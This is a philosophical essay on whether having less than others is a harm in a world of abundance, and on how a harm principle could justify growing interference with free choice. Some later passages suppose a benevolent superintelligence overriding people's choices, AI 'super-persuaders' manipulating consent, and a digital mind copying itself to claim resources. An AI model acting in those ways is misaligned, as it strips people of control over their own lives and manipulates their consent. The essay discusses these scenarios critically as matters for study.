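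The rules of the sale also matter. If the man won by lying to the seller about the woman's finances, he committed the kind of fraud that Mill excludes. The case is less clear if he won only because he inherited shares in the companies that own the machines. Hayek's argument applies to people who agreed to the game and profited from it, and someone born without shares may have done neither. A lottery for the house would give her an equal chance. If she lost, she would miss the house just as much but have less reason to call the result unfair.

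How much she loses depends mainly on what she can have instead. If there is an equally good beach an hour away, the man has done her almost no harm. If she grew up in the house, she might still feel that she had lost her home even if machines built her a perfect copy somewhere else. A neighbour who wants the best house in town has no substitute for first place in that ranking, though he may come to care more about being the best gardener.

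Substitutes can also run out gradually. If the man goes on to buy every beach house in the country, each purchase may look as harmless as the first until nobody else can live by the sea. Hayden Wilkinson raises a similar problem. If someone does serious harm by spending 50 cents on wheat bread twenty times, it would be strange to approve of each purchase and condemn only the total.

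## Whether having less than others is a harm when no one lacks anything

The woman who lost the beach house lost it because a man outbid her, but many people in a rich society would have less than others without having lost any contest. Suppose a gardener lives in a comfortable flat, is in excellent health and can have anything that machines make. The families on the hill own islands, vineyards and most of the shares in the machines. They took none of this from her, and she wouldn't have a better flat if they were poorer.

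### Measuring relative deprivation

Relative deprivation means having less than others in one's comparison group, however much one has. The British sociologist W. G. Runciman defined it more narrowly in *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966). He counted a person as relatively deprived of something if she doesn't have it, sees that someone else does (or once had it herself, or expects to), wants it, and thinks it feasible for her to have it.

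Abundance affects these conditions in different ways. A gardener who wants a new coat can have one within the hour, so she won't stay deprived of one. She isn't relatively deprived of an island either, if she thinks she could never own one. But people who grow up with machines that can do almost anything may come to think they could have far more, and so feel deprived of things their grandparents never hoped for.

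*Relative Deprivation and the Gini Coefficient* (Yitzhaki 1979) expresses part of Runciman's idea as a number. A person's deprivation is the sum of the gaps between her income and the income of each person who earns more, divided by the number of people in the society. If three people earn 10, 20 and 30, the poorest has a deprivation of (10 + 20)/3 = 10, the middle one 10/3 ≈ 3.33, and the richest 0. The average is about 4.44.

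Yitzhaki proves that this average always equals mean income multiplied by the Gini coefficient, a common index of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has everything. Here the mean is 20 and the Gini coefficient is 0.22. The table shows two ways the three people could become richer.

| Change | Incomes | Average deprivation | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
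| None | 10, 20, 30 | 4.44 | 0.22 |
| Everyone's income rises tenfold | 100, 200, 300 | 44.4 | 0.22 |
| Everyone receives 100 more | 110, 120, 130 | 4.44 | 0.04 |

If every income rises tenfold, relative deprivation measured in dollar gaps also rises tenfold, while proportional inequality stays the same. A large equal payment to everyone nearly eliminates proportional inequality without changing the dollar gaps. Neither change affects anyone's rank. Whether abundance enlarges relative deprivation therefore depends on which gaps matter to people. McAdams's *Relative Preferences* lists several possibilities, including wanting to come first, to avoid coming last, and to be as little as possible below the average. A tenfold rise in every income wouldn't affect who comes first or last, but it would put those below the average further from it if they measured the distance in dollars.

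Yitzhaki also defines a person's satisfaction as mean income minus her deprivation. If the richest person's income rises from 30 to 60, the poorest person's deprivation rises from 10 to 20, but the mean also rises from 20 to 30, so her satisfaction stays at 10. We can't determine from the mathematics which measure better reflects how her life is going.

The formula also leaves out most of what Runciman required. It counts every gap, whether or not the poorer person knows about it or wants the money. A hermit with the lowest income in the country would have the highest score even if he were content. And if food, clothes and medicine cost almost nothing, a gap of a million dollars may mean only that the richer person has a better view.

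### The case against calling it a harm

Someone who thinks the gardener has no complaint could argue as follows:

1. She has everything she needs.
2. So she can complain only about how she compares with others.
3. A comparison can affect her only through her feelings.
4. Those feelings are envy.
5. Envy gives nobody a claim on other people.

The argument concludes that a person who lacks nothing has no claim on anyone just because she has less than others. It doesn't show that having less is harmless to her, because something can be bad for a person without giving her a claim.

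The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt defends a view like the first two steps in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He holds that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, and that if everyone did, it wouldn't matter that some had more. He imagines ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If they shared the medicine equally, each would get four units and all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight of them could save those eight. Frankfurt also thinks that people who worry about equality spend too much time on what others have and too little on finding out what they themselves need.

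The fourth and fifth steps draw heavily on Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he describes an envious person as one who, if he can't have what somebody else has, would rather they didn't have it either. Nozick also doubts that equal wealth would cure envy, because people judge how well they do something by how well others do it. A man in a remote village who sinks 15 basketball shots out of 150 may think he is very good until a professional player arrives. Hardly anyone takes pride in being able to talk, since almost everyone can. If Nozick is right, people in a world of abundance who all spoke ten languages would take no pride in it and would compare themselves in some other way.

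The levelling-down objection is another reason to doubt complaints about gaps. If a storm sank every yacht the families on the hill own, the gap between them and the gardener would shrink, but she would gain nothing. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that the storm made things better in at least one way. Many philosophers find this too strange to accept.

### Needs that rise with other people's wealth

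The first step assumes that we can tell what someone needs without looking at what others have, and Adam Smith disagreed. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he counted something as a necessity if custom made it indecent for even the poorest respectable people to go without it. The Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but in most of Europe in Smith's time, a day labourer would be "ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt".

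Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, uses Smith's example of the labourer to distinguish two claims that people often confuse: that a person achieves less than others, and that she achieves less in absolute terms because she has fallen behind them. The labourer needs to be able to go out without shame, rather than with less shame than his neighbours, and he can't do so if they all have linen shirts and he has none.

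Sen uses the word "capability" for what a person is able to do or be. A commodity such as a bicycle gives most people the capability to get around, but not someone whose disability prevents him from riding it. Sen concludes that poverty is absolute in terms of capabilities but often relative in terms of commodities. For example, the capability to appear in public without shame stays the same over the centuries, while the clothes it requires become more expensive.

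Some of his other examples don't depend on feelings. A child in Britain or Ireland might be unable to follow her lessons without a television at home, while a child in Tanzania could get the same schooling without one. Where most families own cars, the buses may be so bad that a family without a car can hardly travel. Where most people own freezers, shops may change in ways that make life difficult for anyone without one. In each case, other people's wealth leaves someone less able to do something she could have done in a poorer society. The third step of the argument is false in these cases, because she would face these difficulties even if she never compared herself with anyone.

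Sen argues against the view that poverty is just a form of inequality. He thinks it would be absurd to call someone poor because he could buy only one Cadillac a day when others could buy two. A purely relative measure could also miss a disaster like the Dutch famine of 1944–45, when hunger was so widespread that the gaps between people might have shown little of it.

The British sociologist Peter Townsend held a more relative view of poverty. He helped persuade researchers that it had survived in Britain after the war, although surveys based on older standards suggested otherwise. In York, the share of working-class people below a fixed poverty line fell from 31 per cent in 1936 to under 3 per cent in 1951. Townsend set the line at 140 per cent of the basic rate of state assistance, plus rent, and found that one in seven Britons was poor in 1960. He later argued that societies keep creating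 new needs, and that thinking this through "dissolves the idea of 'absolute' need". Lacking a better rule, he suggested raising the standard of sufficiency in line with average income.

Townsend objected in 1985 that even the needs Sen treated as basic are social. How much food people need depends partly on the work their society gives them, and a house has to provide whatever privacy and room for cooking, working and play that society expects. Townsend thought Sen's approach was still too individualistic. Sen replied that year in *A Sociological Approach to the Measurement of Poverty* that "absolute" means judging a person by whether she reaches a certain minimum, not by how far she is behind others. He said this minimum could differ between times and places.

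On this definition, the two agree about most real cases. Both can say that a British child needs more than a Tanzanian child to take part in school, and both can let the list of necessities grow. Silva-Leander later proposed defining poverty in terms of autonomy, which was meant to fit both views. Data from the Philippines, Chile and the UK showed that poor people had very similar levels of autonomy in all three countries, whatever their absolute incomes.

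In a world of abundance, however, Sen's and Townsend's rules could set different floors (the level of provision that counts as enough). If average income rose a hundredfold, Townsend's stopgap rule would raise the floor a hundredfold too, while Sen's would raise it only as far as people needed to do the same things as before. If machines had made shirts, televisions and transport almost free, people might need no extra income to do those things. Sen's rule seems better here, because Townsend's would count people as poor even if they could do everything that poverty usually stops people from doing.

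### Goods that are worth less when others have more

In *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006), Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift give a different reason to doubt the third step. They point out that for some goods, such as education, legal representation and the means of political influence, a person's place in the distribution determines how much the good is worth to her in absolute terms. A good lawyer is worth less to the gardener if the families on the hill can hire a better one to oppose her.

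Suppose, as in the contest formula from the discussion of rank, that each side's chance of winning a lawsuit equals its share of the total spending. If the gardener can spend 10 and her opponent 30, she has a 25 per cent chance. If abundance gives each of them ten times as much legal help, her chance stays the same. If a rule limits both to 10, her chance rises to 50 per cent, although her own legal help hasn't improved. She therefore has a reason to want the limit even if she feels no envy.

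Brighouse and Swift conclude that levelling down a positional good always benefits people with less of it in at least one respect. This would answer the levelling-down objection for such goods, because someone gains. Levelling down would then also appeal to people who don't value equality in itself but want to help the badly off or make sure everyone has enough.

Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that their conclusion is false as a general rule. Suppose ten people want three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If we narrow the gaps in education but keep the order the same, the same three people get the jobs. If we give everyone the same education, there are still only three jobs, and employers need some other way to choose. The seven who missed out might do better under the new method, but Tyssedal thinks this possibility is too insubstantial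 to count as a benefit.

Tyssedal is right about the first change when jobs go strictly by rank. But in a lawsuit the better-funded side is only more likely to win, so narrowing the gap in funding helps the other side even if that side still has less money. The second change could also help more than Tyssedal allows. If employers chose by lottery instead of by education, each of the seven would go from no chance of an attractive job to a 30 per cent chance, and few people would call that insubstantial. The three at the top would lose as much in total as the seven gained, because there would still be only three attractive jobs.

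In *Priority and position*, Freiman (2013) objects that many goods on Brighouse and Swift's list aren't positional. In his view, a good is positional only if a larger supply can't make it more valuable to people with less of it without changing their rank. Votes meet this condition, since doubling everyone's votes gives nobody more power. So do starting positions in a race, because moving every runner forward by the same distance helps no one win.

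Education as a route to jobs fails the test. Freiman imagines that Donna, who has a doctorate, beats Mary, who has a master's degree, to a post at a research institute. Donna cures cancer there and later uses her new funding to hire Mary for a better job than the one Mary lost. Donna's extra education has made Mary's more useful, even though Mary still has less of it. A policy of equalising education would defeat its own purpose if it opened five jobs to people like Mary but prevented six others from being created.

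Like Will Wilkinson, Freiman thinks people can gain self-respect from many rankings, and he argues that richer societies create more of them. He adds that narrowing the gaps in wealth won't satisfy people who care only about rank. The opera singer Maria Callas demanded one dollar more than a company's next best-paid singer, and a smaller fee would have pleased her as long as she kept the extra dollar. If everyone had the same wealth, people might look for another way to stand out. An American student may be proud of writing in Latin, but the Roman poet Lucretius probably wasn't, because other Romans could do it too.

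These points are strong against the claim that a rich society must make its poorer members feel worthless, but much weaker against the example of the gardener in court. Freiman's job examples also depend on growth creating more of what people compete for, and under abundance growth would already have supplied most of what it can. The goods still scarce would mostly be those that pass his test, such as votes and first places, along with some that nature limits, such as beaches. Brighouse and Swift's argument would therefore apply to fewer goods under abundance, but it would fit those goods better than it fits education today.

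### Inferior standing

Suppose the families on the hill supply the whole town generously with everything their machines can make. By custom, the townspeople step aside for them in the street and never contradict them, and nobody on the hill would marry or befriend anyone from below. The townspeople have grown up with this and don't mind. They have enough and feel no envy, so the argument that having less than others does them no harm implies that nothing is wrong.

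Philosophers called relational egalitarians disagree. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a society whose members stand as equals. Once everyone has what they need to function as an equal, she finds further income gaps much less troubling, as long as the rich can't easily turn their money into higher status or more influence over elections.

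The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon objects to inequality partly because it can mark some people as inferior. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, describes Scanlon's idea of associational goods, which are opportunities for valuable relationships. People with low standing may seem less eligible as friends, colleagues, neighbours or spouses. Cass points out that such exclusion is objectionable even if it doesn't damage anyone's self-respect.

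The families also have power over the town. If they can stop the machines whenever they like, the townspeople depend on their goodwill, even if the families never do it. Philip Pettit calls this domination in *Republicanism* (1997), and compares it to being the slave of a kindly master, who may let the slave do as he pleases all his life without making him free. The townspeople can't be sure they have everything they need if the families can take it away tomorrow.

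Giving everyone the same goods wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Cass compares two societies in which people have equal rights and resources. In one, everybody knows that people have equal shares because they are equals. In the other, the shares happen to be equal, but nobody knows what others have, and the distribution is no sign of anyone's standing. Only the people in the first society have equal status as citizens. By this reasoning, the gardener lacks that status if she gets her supplies as a favour, even when the families get the same supplies.

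It's less clear that low standing harms people who never notice it. On a counterfactual comparative account, it harms the townspeople only if their lives would otherwise have gone better. Many would have valued the friendships and marriages they would have had across the town. But if those relationships would have been no better than the ones they have, a critic could say that the families wrong them without harming them. Low standing is itself a harm only if people have an interest in being others' equals, apart from any benefits equality brings them. Feinberg's account could allow for such an interest if people care deeply about being equals, but contented townspeople don't care deeply about it.

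### Envy

The fourth step of the argument treats every painful comparison as envy. McAdams sees envy as only one of a larger group of preferences about how one's position compares with others'. He describes a person who has more than average and would be happier if others caught up, which is nearly the opposite of envy. The complaint of the lower-paid Indian factory workers also seems to have been at least partly about fairness.

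The American philosopher John Rawls thought that even real envy is sometimes reasonable. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he says that a person's position can be so much lower than others' that it wounds his self-respect, and that it would then be unfair to ask him to overcome his envy. But Rawls expected that in a just society people would mostly compare themselves with others in their own clubs and associations, and take less notice of larger gaps.

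The fifth step is the most convincing. If the gardener is miserable only because the families have vineyards, and she would feel better if frost killed the vines, it's hard to see why they should give up anything for her. But her misery is still bad for her, just as a phobia is bad for someone who knows spiders are harmless. She might have good reason to want it gone, and a friend might have good reason to help her.

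### What would survive full provision

Shame over possessions would probably fade. Cass imagines a very rich society where people need cashmere shirts and crocodile shoes to pass as normal. If machines could make both for everyone, nobody would have to go without. Custom might then demand something machines can't make, such as a shirt sewn by a famous tailor. But Smith's labourer was ashamed because almost everyone else had linen. If only one person in ten could own the tailor's shirts, going without could hardly disgrace the other nine. They might want one, as people now want a sports car, without feeling ashamed to go out in another shirt.

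Attitudes to possessions can also change by themselves. Cass notes that people in Maoist China stigmatised wealth, and that poverty could be a sign of commitment to the cause.

Some forms of exclusion from shared life would remain. A free phone, an address and a way to pay would let everyone do most of what people now need money for, but no machine can make the gardener's neighbours invite her to dinner. Freiman thinks that a rich society has a group for almost everyone, and that people care most about belonging to small groups. Cass replies that belonging to a small group doesn't guarantee acceptance in society generally. For example, someone who wins a Paralympic event may gain a great deal of self-respect and still face stigma in the street.

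Abundance could also create a new kind of exclusion, much like that of Sen's child without a television. Suppose nearly all parents give their children a safe treatment that greatly improves memory, and teachers and playmates come to rely on it. A child whose guardian refuses it has the same memory as any child today, but she can't follow the lessons or the games. She could have followed them if the treatment had never existed. So besides having less than the other children, she has lost a capability that an ordinary child has now. If the guardian refused something that only a few children had, the child would lose much less.

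No amount of production could make up for a lack of political voice. Suppose a town has 100 people with one vote each, and the council gives ten of them ten extra votes apiece. The other ninety keep their votes, but their share of the total falls from 90 per cent to 45 per cent, so they can no longer outvote the ten even if they all agree. Voice might matter more under abundance, once the main political questions were about the things that stay scarce, such as who may build on the beach. But an equal voice, unlike first place, is something everyone can have at once.

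Wealth is less dangerous to others when it can't buy such things. Smith thought European lords lost their power over their tenants partly because they began to spend their money on "trinkets and baubles" instead of supporting many dependents. The families on the hill threaten the gardener's political voice much less if they spend everything on yachts than if they spend it on elections.

Abundance would also not remove the loss of coming second in a game one chose, because the prize is beating everyone else. Cass calls such a prize a position-defined good, unlike education, whose link with rank depends on how employers behave. If every runner received a gold medal, the medals would no longer be what the runners wanted. A runner who trained for ten years and came second has lost something she cared about, so on Feinberg's account her defeat sets back an interest. But she wanted a contest she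 could lose, since winning any other kind would have meant little to her. Her loss is therefore real but seems a poor reason for complaint, at least if the race was fair and she still has other things to live for.

### A bad condition and a harmful choice

Even if having less is bad for someone, it doesn't follow that any particular person harmed her. Unruh used the broken nose to make the same distinction. The labourer who has no linen shirt can feel ashamed because thousands of other people bought one. If any one buyer had gone without, the custom would have been the same and the labourer would have been just as ashamed, so on the counterfactual account no single buyer harmed him. One could say, as Feit does of other cases, that the buyers harmed him together. But most of them only wanted a comfortable shirt or to avoid the same shame.

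Yitzhaki's formula gives a similar result for incomes, though here one person's effect on another is small instead of zero. If the richest of 1,000 people gains another $1 million, everyone else's deprivation rises by $1 million divided by 1,000, or $1,000. The total increase for the other 999 people is $999,000, almost as much as he gained. This is a serious harm spread thinly over many people only if deprivation measures something that is bad for them. Yitzhaki's other measure, satisfaction, doesn't fall for anyone. If the man earned the money by inventing a better medicine, the others are probably better off, despite the larger gap.

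In other cases, a single choice has a large effect. The guardian who refuses the memory treatment knows which child he will exclude, and she could take part if he agreed. The council that hands out the extra votes harms ninety people it could name. If citizens are entitled to an equal voice, it also harms them on a moralised baseline. The ten residents who accept the votes are harder to judge, because if one of them refused the ten extra votes, the ninety would still have less than half the total (90 of 190, or about 47 per cent).

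The gardener with no dinner invitations is more like the labourer than the child. Each neighbour who doesn't invite her may prefer other company, and one more invitation from any of them would help her a little without ending her isolation. She could be worse off than the runner who came second, although only the runner can name the person who put her in that position.

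## How much free choice is left if these harms justify interference

The runner who came second would have won if her rival had stayed at home, and the child who can't follow her lessons would be able to if her guardian had agreed to the treatment. If losses like these justify interference, people could lose much of their freedom to choose as the world gets richer. The argument goes as follows:

1. The state may override a choice that does more than a certain amount of harm to someone else.
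2. The harm is the gap between how well off that person is and how well off she could have been.
3. How well off people could be keeps rising.
4. So the state may override more and more choices, even if nobody behaves any worse than before.

Suppose the state may stop a choice only if it does more than 50 units of harm. A neighbour cuts off a woman's supply of goods, leaving her with 10 units. If she could have had 20, he does 10 units of harm and may go ahead. If she could have had 100, he does 90 and the state may stop him.

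If each doubling of the economy adds 10 to what she could have had, the harm rises from 10 to 50 in four doublings and then passes the limit. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, note that world output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century. At that rate, the harm would take about 140 years to reach 50. They also cite Robin Hanson's argument that the economy could double every year, or even every month, once computers can run copies of human brains. At that pace, the neighbour could lose his freedom within a few years.

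The same thing can happen to many choices at once. Suppose a man has a hundred habits, the first of which deprives someone of 1 per cent of what she could have had, the second of 2 per cent, and so on up to 100 per cent. When the most anyone could have is 50, none of his habits crosses the limit. When it is 100, fifty do, and when it is 1,000, ninety-five do.

This argument exaggerates the problem, because abundance also makes most losses quick to repair. It is strongest where repair is slow or impossible, such as when a guardian refuses it or the thing lost is one of a kind.

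The first step also goes further than Mill did. In the passage that Duff and Marshall (2015) quote, he says only that harm to others makes interference "open to discussion". *Harm Principles* explains that preventing harm might be necessary for interference to be permissible, sufficient for it, or one necessary part of a sufficient case. If it is only necessary, a choice that crosses the limit is no longer automatically protected, but the state still needs other reasons to stop it.

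Losing that protection would matter a great deal if a benevolent superintelligence could supply nearly everything and also decided when to override people. Each improvement in what it could offer would raise the baseline and so give it more grounds to overrule anyone who stood in the way, even if it had no interest in power.

High costs now discourage governments from policing private life. Feinberg points out in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* that laws against harmless private conduct are expensive to enforce, and that enforcing them well would require the authorities to look into locked rooms. A superintelligence might watch every room cheaply, but people would lose just as much privacy.

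Wealth can make restrictions more attractive even when the harm stays the same. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares a little about animals but more about people who want cheap meat. She allows factory farming while her society is poor and discourages it once people can easily afford the alternative. But they add that advanced technology could produce meat without animals, so nobody would have to give anything up.

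Four cases with invented figures help to compare the ways to avoid the argument's conclusion. Some philosophers deny that failing to help someone can harm her, and if they are right, the stranger's loss does not count as harm.

| Choice | Before abundance | With abundance |
|---|---|---|
| A guardian refuses a treatment | Child has 10, could have had 20: harm 10 | Child has 10, could have had 100: harm 90 |
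| A man outbids a woman for the beach house | She has 50, could have had 55: harm 5 | She has 90, could have had 110: harm 20 |
| A runner beats a rival to first place | Rival has 50, could have had 65: harm 15 | Rival has 90, could have had 105: harm 15 |
| A man declines to help a stranger | Stranger has 10, could have had 20: harm 10 | Stranger has 10, could have had 100: harm 90 |

If the limit is 50, all four are free to choose before abundance. After abundance, the state may override the guardian and the man who ignores the stranger, but not the bidder or the runner.

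### Raising the limit

The limit could rise with the baseline. For example, the state might step in only if someone loses more than half of what she could have had. The man with a hundred habits would then keep fifty of them however rich the world became. The bidder and the runner would also stay free, since the people they beat lose less than a fifth of what they could have had.

This doesn't help the guardian. The child has 10 however much the treatment could have given her, so as the treatment improves, her loss rises from 50 per cent of what she could have had to 90 per cent, and approaches 100 per cent. The same is true of the stranger.

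A proportional limit also protects people less as they have more to lose. Someone who could have had 1,000 might lose 499, several times the total welfare of anyone in the table, and the state would have no reason to help. Setting the limit at a half rather than a third is also hard to justify. The Victorian Web describes a similar difficulty for Mill. Once harm includes more than bodily injury, it is hard to find a stopping point that isn't arbitrary and doesn't depend on disputed values.

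The limit would have to rise by as much as the baseline does to stop the guardian's refusal from crossing it as medicine improves. Suppose the limit is *b* − *f*, where *b* is the baseline and *f* is a fixed number. The harm is *b* − *w*, where *w* is how well off the choice leaves someone, so it exceeds the limit exactly when *w* is less than *f*. The baseline cancels out, and the state may step in only when a choice leaves someone below the fixed floor *f*.

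### A fixed floor

If the floor is 30, the state may override the guardian, because the child has only 10 and the treatment would lift her above the floor. But if she already had 40, the guardian could refuse a treatment that would have raised her to 1,000. Diekema's threshold for medical refusals, if set at a fixed level, would likewise let parents deny a child centuries of healthy life, provided she lived as long as people do now.

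The bidder and the runner stay free, since nobody in those cases falls below the floor of 30. The stranger does, but that doesn't determine who must help him. If a public fund helps him, the man who walked past keeps nearly all his freedom and pays a small tax.

Abundance makes such a fund much easier to afford. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5 per cent of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year if output grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 level, which takes about six doublings. They say the most important thing in a very rich world is that generosity stays above zero, and they call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity". A rich state that gave 0.1 per cent of its output might transform lives everywhere, so going from nothing to 0.1 per cent could matter more than going from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

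The rich might not pay for the fund voluntarily. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. They see this as weak evidence that people won't give a larger share as they get richer. But even a constant share of a growing economy would eventually be enough to pay for a floor.

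A floor also stays fixed only if people agree not to change it. Once every other child has had a treatment that improves memory, a child without it may need it to take part in school. By Sen's reasoning, the floor would then include the treatment.

### Counting only entitlements

We could also leave the limit where it is and count fewer losses as harms. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) repeats his requirement that a harm must violate the victim's rights. If the contest was fair, this excludes the losses of the runner's rival and the woman who wanted the beach house. The guardian's refusal counts as a harm only if the child has a right to the treatment.

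The man may have a duty to help even a stranger. Many lawyers have opposed laws that require easy rescues, but Feinberg defends such laws. He thinks their opponents confuse helping someone in danger with giving him a gift he has no claim to. On Feinberg's view, if the stranger were drowning and a machine could save him, the man would have a duty to call it. He would have more such duties as machines made more rescues easy. But if the stranger were safe and help would only improve his life, the man would still be free not to help.

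So the baseline for harm can rise again if people become entitled to more. Tahzib quotes Raz's view that one person can harm another by denying him what he is due, which leaves him worse off than he should be. The guardian's refusal does as much harm as it did on the counterfactual account if children become entitled to whatever machines can provide, but it may do none if they are entitled only to what children have now.

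Feinberg also holds that a person can't be wronged by something she fully consents to. This principle would help protect people from a ruler who overrides their choices for their own good, but Bostrom and colleagues think advanced AI could undermine it, because a "super-persuader" might be able to talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" approved the deal. Needing a guardian's approval would put an adult in much the same position as the child.

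### Compensating people who lose

The state could allow a harmful choice and compensate for the loss instead of stopping the choice. This leaves people freer, although a high enough charge can stop someone almost as effectively as a ban. Richard Arneson makes this point in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, where he also reports Feinberg's answer that punishment differs in kind from a tax because punishment condemns the offender.

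Compensation works best for the stranger, because a machine can give him what the man withheld with almost no burden on anyone. Compensation works much less well for the child, who can't get back years of pain or missed lessons. The legal scholar Gregory Keating argues that it is reasonable to take more care to avoid severe, irreparable injuries than mild, fully repairable ones. He also notes that American negligence law uses money damages to make people careful but doesn't put a full price on death. A rich guardian who could refuse a lifesaving treatment by paying a fee would treat the fee as a small expense.

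Bostrom and colleagues suggest paying for some risks in advance, especially when a victim would be dead before anyone could compensate her. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the danger if someone built a superintelligence. They think fairness requires that she also share in the benefits if it goes well. But they warn that charging for every risk could discourage useful experiments unless the people who run them are also rewarded for the good they do.

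The beach house shows why compensation becomes harder as goods become cheap. The woman has lost 20 units of welfare. If each doubling of her goods adds 10, she needs four times as many goods to make up for the loss. If machines already give everyone as much as they want, more goods won't help her at all. The man would have to offer something scarce, such as a month in the house every summer.

First place is harder still, because the winner can't share it and remain the only winner. He could give his rival the prize money, but she trained to come first. Charges such as Frank's consumption tax can reduce the waste in competing for rank, but they can't raise the losers' rank.

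### Dividing what is scarce

Another solution is to give everyone a fair share of scarce resources and let them use it as they like. A person would then count as harming others only if she took more than her share or damaged someone else's, no matter what others could have done with hers. Her freedom wouldn't shrink just because technology made her share more useful.

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin described one way to divide resources in *What Is Equality?* (1981). Shipwrecked people on an empty island each receive the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for everything there. The division is fair if nobody prefers another person's whole set of purchases to her own. If the man spends most of his shells on the beach house, the woman has more left to bid for other scarce things. She may still want the house, but she could have won it by giving up as much as he did.

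After superintelligence, the shares might be much larger. Forethought imagines that most people want a future that fits common-sense ideas of a good life, while a smaller group wants as much total well-being as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and both might get nearly everything they wanted. People could also trade, because some would care more about nearby stars and others about having resources soon. Superintelligent systems might help by finding good bargains and making contracts impossible to break.

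Trade would help much less if two groups each wanted unlimited resources for incompatible purposes. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob want to worship different gods, so they may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The essay also notes that bargains depend on how much power people start with and what happens if they don't agree, so trade can't make up for an unfair initial division.

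Equal shares wouldn't settle the runner's case, because a victory can't be divided, and they wouldn't end rivalry between owners of galaxies either. Forethought gives the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival. Equal shares would limit the resources the two could put into this contest, but only one of them could win it.

The man may ignore the stranger as long as the stranger has his own fair share. If the stranger lost his share through bad luck, or was never given one, he still needs a guaranteed minimum. This scheme gives the guardian little freedom, because the child has a share too and he only looks after it for her. When he refuses a treatment that her share could pay for, he isn't choosing how to spend his own.

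Creating new people complicates the division of resources. Suppose 100 people each hold 1 per cent of the resources, and one of them is a digital mind that makes 99 copies of itself. If everyone now receives an equal share, the original and its copies hold just over half of everything, and each of the others has about half as much as before. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that a right to unlimited reproduction would be hard to defend for digital minds. One possible rule would require anyone who creates a new mind to set aside enough to support it first. A scheme meant to leave people free would then restrict reproduction, which most people now regard as a basic freedom.

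Owners also can't be free to do everything within their shares. Bostrom and colleagues worry that people might create digital minds that can suffer and then mistreat them unseen. Forethought gives the example of Alice threatening to mistreat animals just to make Bob, who cares about them, hand over his resources. Both are good reasons to interfere, but interference can go too far. Forethought warns that under majority rule, most people might ban something they care little about but a minority values highly.

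### Weighing harm against freedom

In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg offers lawmakers maxims for weighing harms, rather than a fixed limit that a choice either crosses or doesn't. Lawmakers should ignore trivial harms. The graver a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be to justify a ban. The more valuable the conduct is, the more risk others should accept. If two people's interests conflict, lawmakers should compare how important those interests are, including the interest in liberty.

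These maxims give sensible answers in the four cases. If the treatment has a 95 per cent chance of raising the child from 10 to 100 units, her expected loss without it is 85.5, and the guardian needs a very good reason to refuse. If the chance is 5 per cent, her expected loss is 4.5, and ordinary family considerations might outweigh it. Banning the man from buying the house would mostly move the loss from the woman to him. Banning the runner from winning would ruin the race for everyone, including the rival who wanted to beat her.

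The stranger's case depends heavily on how likely the man's refusal is to affect the outcome. If he is the only person who can call for help, his refusal probably leaves the stranger with 10. If a thousand machines are ready to help, his refusal almost certainly makes no difference. Abundance therefore gives a bystander more freedom in practice, but it gives no more to the guardian, whose refusal still stops all the machines.

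Whether interference is justified could also depend on a person's motives and alternatives. When Feinberg discusses conduct that offends people without harming them, he considers how much the conduct matters to the person doing it, whether they could do it elsewhere, and whether they act from spite. If we extend this to scarce goods, a man who wants to live by the sea has a much better claim to the house than one who buys it only to keep the woman out.

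If only the harms keep growing, weighing them against freedom will favor more and more interference. But freedom may become more valuable too. In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, Feinberg (1978) calls some options more "fecund" than others because they open up more options in turn. He cites curfews as an example of laws that close off far more options than they open. In a world where people could do many more things, losing a basic freedom would close off more of them.

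Suppose the neighbour loses 5 if he is stopped before abundance, and the woman is spared a loss of 10. If he loses 85 when stopped afterwards, and she is spared 90, the net gain is 5 in both cases. The case for stopping him is then no stronger than before, although the harm he does is nine times larger.

People's interest in running their own lives may well grow once their other needs are met, because machines can't decide for them how to live without taking the decision away. Bostrom and colleagues think most people would rather be certain of controlling their own lives than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. They conclude that people should keep a decent amount of control over their own lives, perhaps through rights that nobody can take away.

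But people might come to care less about making their own decisions. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people might eventually find it "quaint and perverse" to take part in politics if doing so only made the results worse. Someone whose AI adviser always chose better than she did might feel the same about choosing her own career.

Even if people value their freedom highly, a superintelligence could take too much of it by judging each case separately. Suppose each time it overrides a woman's choice, it spares other people 2 units of harm and harms her by 1. It would approve a thousand such decisions, for an apparent net gain of 1,000 units. But if she no longer decides anything important, the thousand decisions together may harm her by 5,000 units, far more than the 2,000 they spare others. Feinberg describes a similar problem with activities that do no harm until enough people engage in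 them. The superintelligence would likewise need to count the combined harm of its own interference.

This argument is stronger for the bidder, the runner and the man who ignores the stranger than for the guardian. They are deciding how to live their own lives, but the guardian is largely deciding how the child will live. If the treatment would give her more choices as an adult, her interest in running her own life is a reason to overrule him.
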